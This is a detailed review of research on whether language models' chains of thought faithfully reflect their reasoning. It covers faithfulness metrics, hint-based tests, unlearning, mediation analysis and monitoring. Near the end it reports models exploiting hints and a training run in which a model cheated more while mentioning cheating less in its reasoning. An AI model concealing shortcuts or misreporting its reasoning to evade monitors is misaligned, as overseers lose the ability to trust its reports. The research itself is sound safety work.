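Zaman and Srivastava had been more pessimistic in their February 2025 preprint, where they reported that the metrics often failed to beat chance. Part of the difference is that they counted ties as failures in the preprint but as half a point in the published version. The earlier rule pushed metrics with yes-or-no outcomes toward zero. For Simulatability with explanations that Qwen wrote itself, the preprint's scores were .083 on fact-checking, .010 on analogies, .018 on object counting and .000 on the multi-hop task. The published scores are .505, .500, .500 and .500. If the underlying scores did not change, about 84% of the fact-checking pairs were ties, since half a point for each would account for the increase of .422. The new rule makes the comparison with chance fair, but a metric that nearly always ties still cannot distinguish between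 the explanations.

The other important change is in how the metrics treat a rise in confidence. The preprint used the absolute size of the confidence shift, so a model that became more confident when dots replaced its CoT counted as having relied on that CoT. The published version counts only a fall as a sign of faithfulness, which makes more sense. Zaman and Srivastava say in a footnote that this choice significantly affects the results. It is probably the main reason for the reversal in the following table, which shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from their comparison of model sizes.

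| Task | Filler Tokens, preprint | Filler Tokens, published | Paraphrasing, preprint | Paraphrasing, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | .299 | .578 | .509 | .488 |
| Analogy | .229 | .934 | .711 | .304 |
| Object counting | .330 | .663 | .741 | .386 |
| Multi-hop | .520 | .640 | .525 | .440 |

Paraphrasing was ahead on all four tasks in the preprint and behind on all four in the published paper.

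The published paper also leaves out a seventh metric, Counterfactual Edits, which had scored almost zero. That test inserts words into the question and checks whether the model's new explanation mentions them, so it cannot score explanations the researchers prepared in advance.

Model size had no consistent effect in either version. In the published results for models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, Filler Tokens scored .663, .942 and .903 on object counting, and .934, .358 and .218 on analogies. According to the published text, the metric gets worse with size on object counting, which fits the preprint's figures (.330, .195 and .084) but not the published ones.

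### Did the edits change the reasoning?

The whole framework depends on the edits. If the researcher version of the model answers "No" for some reason other than Rihanna being a researcher, the explanation that Zaman and Srivastava label faithful may be unfaithful.

They checked this with perplexity. If an edit worked, the explanation that fits it should be more predictable to the model, and so have lower perplexity, than the other one. With ICE, this was true of nearly all pairs on fact-checking and of fewer on the multi-hop and counting tasks. On the analogies it was true of less than half, probably because the models had learned the real capitals too well. The published paper calls its ICE results on that task unreliable, but the preprint does not include this warning. CC-SHAP's .939 with Gemma, the highest figure in the main table, is therefore poor evidence in its favor. Excluding the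 analogies does not weaken the case for Filler Tokens, which outperformed the other CoT metrics in every comparison on the remaining tasks.

A good perplexity result is still weak evidence about reasoning. With ICE, the edited fact is in the prompt, so a sentence that repeats it will have low perplexity whether or not the model used the fact to answer. Fact-checking offers some further evidence, because the edit should change the answer from "Yes" to "No". On the other three tasks, the correct answer is the same with or without the edit, so a model that didn't use the edit could still answer correctly.

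In one multi-hop example, the explanation is that P. G. Wodehouse died before *The Hunger Games* came out, so it could not have been his favorite book. But the model gives "yes" a probability of .59. The explanation supports "no," so it can hardly be a faithful account of the model's answer.

MEMIT avoids putting the fact in the prompt, but weight edits can be narrow. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* notes that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. MEMIT worked better than ICE on analogies and object counting, but much worse on fact-checking, according to the perplexity check. With MEMIT, Filler Tokens scored .768 on analogies, .496 on object counting and .498 on fact-checking. Failed edits may explain the fact-checking score, but they are a less likely explanation for the object counting score, since MEMIT's edits were more successful than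 ICE's on that task.

The ranking also changed when Qwen wrote its own explanations. Filler Tokens averaged .504 over the four tasks, down from .675 with the prepared explanations, and Paraphrasing came first. Zaman and Srivastava report that the differences between the two kinds of explanation are not statistically significant, and that on the analogy and counting tasks Qwen's explanations often didn't mention the edits. But Filler Tokens also fell from .828 to .485 on fact-checking, where the edits had worked best. Its lead is therefore well supported only for short explanations written to state the edited fact, while people usually want to use these metrics to judge explanations a model wrote itself.

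Zaman and Srivastava add that none of the six metrics shows which part of an explanation is unfaithful. They cite FUR, which tests single reasoning steps by making the model unlearn them, as a first attempt to identify the unfaithful parts.

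## Whether a chain of thought must mention a hint to be faithful, 2025–2026

Much of the evidence that CoTs are unfaithful comes from tests that use planted hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer and its CoT does not mention the hint, they count the CoT as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava call this test Biasing Features.

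Miles Turpin and colleagues used such hints in their 2023 paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which write a long CoT before they answer. Anthropic, whose alignment team ran the study, reports that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The same year, Fazl Barez and colleagues published *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*.

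Zaman and Srivastava dispute this conclusion in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, posted in December 2025. They argue that a model computes in parallel across the whole network, while a CoT is linear text, so the CoT has to leave things out. A CoT that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without being unfaithful.

The first version covered three small models because the researchers lacked the computing power for larger ones. The revised version, which appeared at ACL in July 2026, adds Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B, a second judge model, and examples of how hints change a CoT. Its abstract is also more cautious. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* now states that the authors "do not claim all CoTs are faithful", only that missing hint words are not enough to prove a CoT unfaithful.

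### The same CoTs under three tests

Zaman and Srivastava used two sets of science questions, ARC-Easy and OpenbookQA, and a set of yes-or-no questions, StrategyQA. They picked the hinted answer at random from the options the model had not chosen, and gave the hint in one of three ways:

- Professor: a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain option.
- Metadata: the answer inside XML tags, a format for labeling data.
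- Black squares: squares that mark the correct option in several worked examples and the hinted option in the question itself.

The models did not mention the hint in about 80% or more of the cases where they switched answers, and in nearly all of them with metadata and black squares. Zaman and Srivastava then applied two other tests to the CoTs that did not mention the hint. One was Filler Tokens, which had performed best in their previous paper. It replaces the CoT with "..." and counts the CoT as faithful if the answer changes.

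The other was FUR (Faithfulness through Unlearning Reasoning Steps), which Martin Tutek, Belinkov and colleagues published in 2025. FUR trains the model to make one step of its CoT less likely, then asks the question again without a CoT. If the answer changes, the model was relying on the information in that step. A CoT counts as faithful if it has at least one such step.

The table shows the results for two models on ARC-Easy with the professor hint.

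| | gemma-3-4b-it | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,376 | 2,376 |
| Switched to the hinted answer | 1,427 | 161 |
| Switched without mentioning the hint | 1,181 | 158 |
| Of these, faithful under Filler Tokens | 531 of 1,181 (45%) | 61 of 158 (39%) |
| Of these, faithful under FUR | 239 of 711 (34%) | 54 of 83 (65%) |

Gemma followed the professor's hint on 60% of the questions and Llama on 7%. The models differ even more on the other tasks. With the same hint, 32 of Llama's 34 usable CoTs on OpenbookQA and 47 of 56 on StrategyQA were faithful according to FUR. For Gemma, the counts were 25 of 191 on OpenbookQA and none of 83 on StrategyQA, and none of those 83 passed Filler Tokens either. The abstract's figure of more than 50% "in some models" therefore does not apply to Gemma.

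FUR could test only some of the CoTs because it requires the model to give the same answer with and without a CoT. Filler Tokens tests for nearly the opposite, an answer that changes without the CoT, so the two tests pass mostly different CoTs. If a CoT passes Filler Tokens, the model needed the text to reach the hinted answer, whereas if it passes FUR, the model would have given that answer anyway but relied on something the text also states.

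### How far to trust FUR and the judge

Unlearning a step can damage the model more widely. To check for this, Zaman and Srivastava counted how often the model's answers to 20 other questions stayed the same. For Gemma on ARC-Easy with the professor hint, 92.5% of those answers stayed the same. If each unlearned step had a separate 7.5% chance of changing the answer by accident, a five-step CoT would pass FUR 32% of the time regardless of its content. The observed rate was 34%. Accidents probably cluster on questions where the model is unsure, which would make the accidental pass rate lower than 32%, but Gemma's result is still weak evidence of faithfulness. Llama-3.2-3B's result is stronger evidence. It kept 97.6% of its other answers, so the same calculation gives 11%, far below its observed rate of 65%.

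Whether a CoT counts as faithful also depends on the learning rate used for unlearning. For Gemma on ARC-Easy without hints, the share of CoTs counted as faithful rose from 3% at the lowest rate tested to 100% at the highest. The researchers chose the rate that unlearned the most while leaving at least 95% of other answers unchanged. This is reasonable, but a slightly different limit could have given a very different percentage.

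Of the 318 silent CoTs that Llama-3-8B, the third small model, produced on ARC-Easy with the professor hint, 240 were empty or only repeated an end-of-text symbol. Biasing Features counts an empty CoT as unfaithful, so most of this model's apparent unfaithfulness came from missing text. That supports the complaint that the hint test overstates unfaithfulness, but it also leaves little for the other tests to examine. FUR could use 28 of the 318, and none of the 45 for black squares on OpenbookQA.

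Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, judged whether each CoT acknowledged the hint. The CoT had to make clear that the hint had influenced the answer, so naming the professor was not enough. Zaman and Srivastava labeled 100 cases by hand and found that the judge's labels matched theirs on 80, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. These rates imply that 16 of the CoTs acknowledged the hint, and that the judge identified 5 of them, missed 11, and wrongly marked 9 others as acknowledging it.

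Such mistakes could inflate the results, since a CoT that acknowledges the hint might be more likely to pass the other tests. The researchers reran Filler Tokens and FUR on only the CoTs that contained no hint words, and the percentages fell slightly in a few settings. For the revision, they did the same with Filler Tokens on the two larger models and again found the overall pattern unchanged. They also tried GPT-4o as the judge, which had 80% precision but missed about as many acknowledgments as gpt-oss-20b did.

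### Sampling more CoTs

If a CoT omits the hint because it has limited room, giving the model more room should bring the hint out. Zaman and Srivastava decided against asking for longer CoTs, because a model may stop early anyway, and forcing it to continue may produce unnatural text. They sampled 128 CoTs for each question instead and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* mentions the hint:

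$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of samples in which the model switched to the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those that acknowledge the hint, and the average is over questions. The fraction is the chance that *k* samples drawn from the *n* are all silent. For example, if the model switched in 20 samples and acknowledged the hint in 2, then

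- faithful@1 = 2/20 = .10
- faithful@4 = 1 − 3,060/4,845 = .37
- faithful@16 = 1 − 153/4,845 = .97

With the professor hint, Gemma's faithful@16 averaged close to .9 across the three tasks. The two small Llama models also improved with more samples but stayed below .5. With the metadata and black-squares hints, scores hardly rose, except for Llama-3.2-3B on StrategyQA. Zaman and Srivastava interpret a rising score as a sign that the chain of thought is incomplete, and a flat score as a sign that it is genuinely unfaithful.

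The difference between hints comes largely from how often a single CoT mentions them. In the main experiment, where the model always wrote its most likely next word, Gemma acknowledged the professor in 17% of its ARC-Easy switches and the metadata in 0.4%. If every attempt had those chances, 16 attempts would include at least one acknowledgment 95% of the time for the professor and 7% for the metadata. Models may rarely mention tags and squares because these are part of the formatting, while a professor's opinion is an ordinary thing to bring up in an argument.

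faithful@*k* rises whenever *c* is above zero and some samples are silent, so the increase itself cannot distinguish a model that lacks room from one that usually conceals the hint and occasionally doesn't. Nor do the samples give any single CoT more room. The abstract attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to "tight token limits", but each of the 16 CoTs is about as long as before, and a user normally sees only one. Anthropic reports that in its experiments the unfaithful CoTs were substantially longer than the faithful ones, which also counts against a shortage of space. On the other side, Zaman and Srivastava cite a finding by James Chua and Owain Evans that models trained to reason at length mention hints more often.

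The judge's errors matter more here than for Filler Tokens and FUR. In the hand-labeled sample, it wrongly credited 9 of 84 silent CoTs, or 11%. At that rate, it would have an 84% chance of wrongly crediting at least one in a set of 16. The flat scores for metadata and black squares show that the judge did not err this often in every case, but it may have done so with CoTs that name the professor without relying on him. The recheck without hint words doesn't address this, because it covered only the other two tests.

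### Whether the hint works through the text

A common suspicion is that the model takes its answer from the hint and then writes a CoT to justify it. To test this, Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into a direct part and a part that passes through an intermediate variable, here the CoT. Let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer, *x* the question, *x_h* the question with the hint, and *c* and *c_h* the CoTs the model writes for each. Then

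$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\right]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\right]$$

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of .10 with no hint and the original CoT. If adding the hint while keeping that CoT raises the probability to .35, the direct effect is .25. If leaving out the hint but using the CoT written under its influence raises the probability from .10 to .50, the indirect effect is .40.

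With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three tasks, although the CoTs did not mention the hint. The direct effect was larger for Gemma on ARC-Easy and OpenbookQA, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, and the indirect effect with the black squares hint. The revision repeats the professor analysis on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B and keeps the conclusion that an unmentioned hint can act through the CoT.

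They also report that these CoTs raise the probability of the hinted option and lower that of the others. This adds little, because any probability the hinted option gains must come from the other options, unless the model was giving some probability to words that are not options.

In a separate analysis, they used the logit lens, which translates a model's internal values into words. In CoTs that never mentioned the professor, words such as "Stanford" were among the model's top five candidates at certain points, often near the word "answer", after "however", or at the start of a numbered step. The hint was apparently still active while the model was writing.

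An indirect effect above zero is not hard to get, though. The example CoTs that Zaman and Srivastava print end by stating an answer. If that last sentence stays in when they insert the CoT into the prompt without the hint, the model can simply copy the answer. Even a CoT written purely to justify the hint would then have an indirect effect.

One of their examples is whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the CoT says that mercury's viscosity is very low, then says that its high viscosity will stop the coin from moving, and the model answers "No". With the professor hint, the CoT says that flowing mercury will pull the coin along, and the model answers "Yes". In another example, a model first says correctly that a computer needs a closed electrical path. After a metadata hint, it reasons that the path must be "unobstructed" and therefore open.

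A CoT influenced by a hint it doesn't mention may well produce the answer. A reader can see which claims support the answer, but not that the model adopted them because of the hint. An indirect effect is evidence that the text influences the answer, but it would be just as large if the model had distorted every statement to fit the hint.

The models' CoTs almost never mention the black squares, however many are generated, and Zaman and Srivastava treat this as genuine unfaithfulness in the faithful@*k* experiment. But in the mediation analysis, they describe CoTs influenced by the same squares as a meaningful intermediate in the model's decision.

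### What a monitor needs to know

For someone reading CoTs to catch misconduct, an unreported influence is a problem even if the CoT helps to produce the answer. Anthropic raises this concern about its own results. Some of its prompts included the answer and a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to a system. In the class of prompts that included these, Claude acknowledged the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose those answers in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they admitted using the hint less than 2% of the time.

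Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test is a useful measure of whether a model reports something that changed its answer, but they object to calling this faithfulness. They recommend using the test alongside mediation analysis and tests that alter the CoT, and they acknowledge that what a model omits is hard to detect with existing methods. For instance, to use mediation analysis, a researcher must already know what the hint is and be able to remove it.

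They also argue that the hint test is closer to measuring plausibility, because it can pass a CoT that mentions a hint the model did not use and fail an accurate CoT that omits the hint. The first reason is less convincing, since the test includes only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer after the hint was added.

They also warn that developers who optimize for this test may get models that learn to talk about hints instead of reporting what drives their decisions. Training that affects the text of a CoT can instead discourage disclosure, as it did in a case at Google. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. During the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of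 cheating in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. Anyone monitoring the first model by its CoT alone would have thought it was improving. Filler Tokens and mediation analysis would not have corrected that impression, since they would measure whether the reasoning helped to produce the solutions.

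### Use and dispute in 2026

In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) use Zaman and Srivastava's argument to reconcile two earlier findings about languages other than English. One study found that models depend more on their chains of thought in these languages than in English, and another found that they almost never mention misleading hints. Resck and colleagues point out that both can be true, because a chain of thought can drive an answer without mentioning a hint.

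Their own experiments treat faithfulness as reliance on the CoT. They gave four models the same exam questions in eight languages and altered the CoTs in four ways drawn from Lanham and colleagues. They also cite Zaman and Srivastava's 2025 paper for the approach. On questions that mainly test knowledge, changing one word of the CoT to its opposite affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. They suggest that models rely on their reasoning when they cannot recall the answer. The comparison is uneven because 97% of the English outputs were valid and only 35% of the Yoruba ones were. Under their definition, a model could be highly faithful in Yoruba and still never mention a hint.

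Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, take a contrasting view. Joe Benton was also one of the authors of the Anthropic hint study. They, too, describe an unmentioned hint as a failure of completeness, but they hold that a CoT must be complete to be faithful. It must also be sufficient, meaning that the answer can be predicted from it, and necessary, meaning that changing it changes the answer. They call a CoT complete if, once you know the CoT, the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer:

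$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$$

where *P* is the prompt, *A* the answer, *C* the CoT, and *I* the information that the prompt and the answer still share when the CoT is known.

This is stricter than Zaman and Srivastava's position, because a CoT with a large indirect effect still fails if the hint also has a direct effect. But it does not require the CoT to mention the hint. For example, the coin CoT could pass all three conditions if its claims about mercury fully determined the answer "Yes", even though a reader would not learn about the professor from it.

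Jia and colleagues nevertheless validated their measures by checking whether models acknowledge hints. On difficult science questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged it 89.4% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 54.3%, according to four judge models. Most of the measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. One that compares a model's answers with and without access to the CoT, much as Filler Tokens does, ranked the DeepSeek model higher. Jia and colleagues concluded that this measure is unreliable, but the reversal would also be expected if mentioning a hint and depending on the CoT are separate properties, as Zaman and Srivastava maintain.
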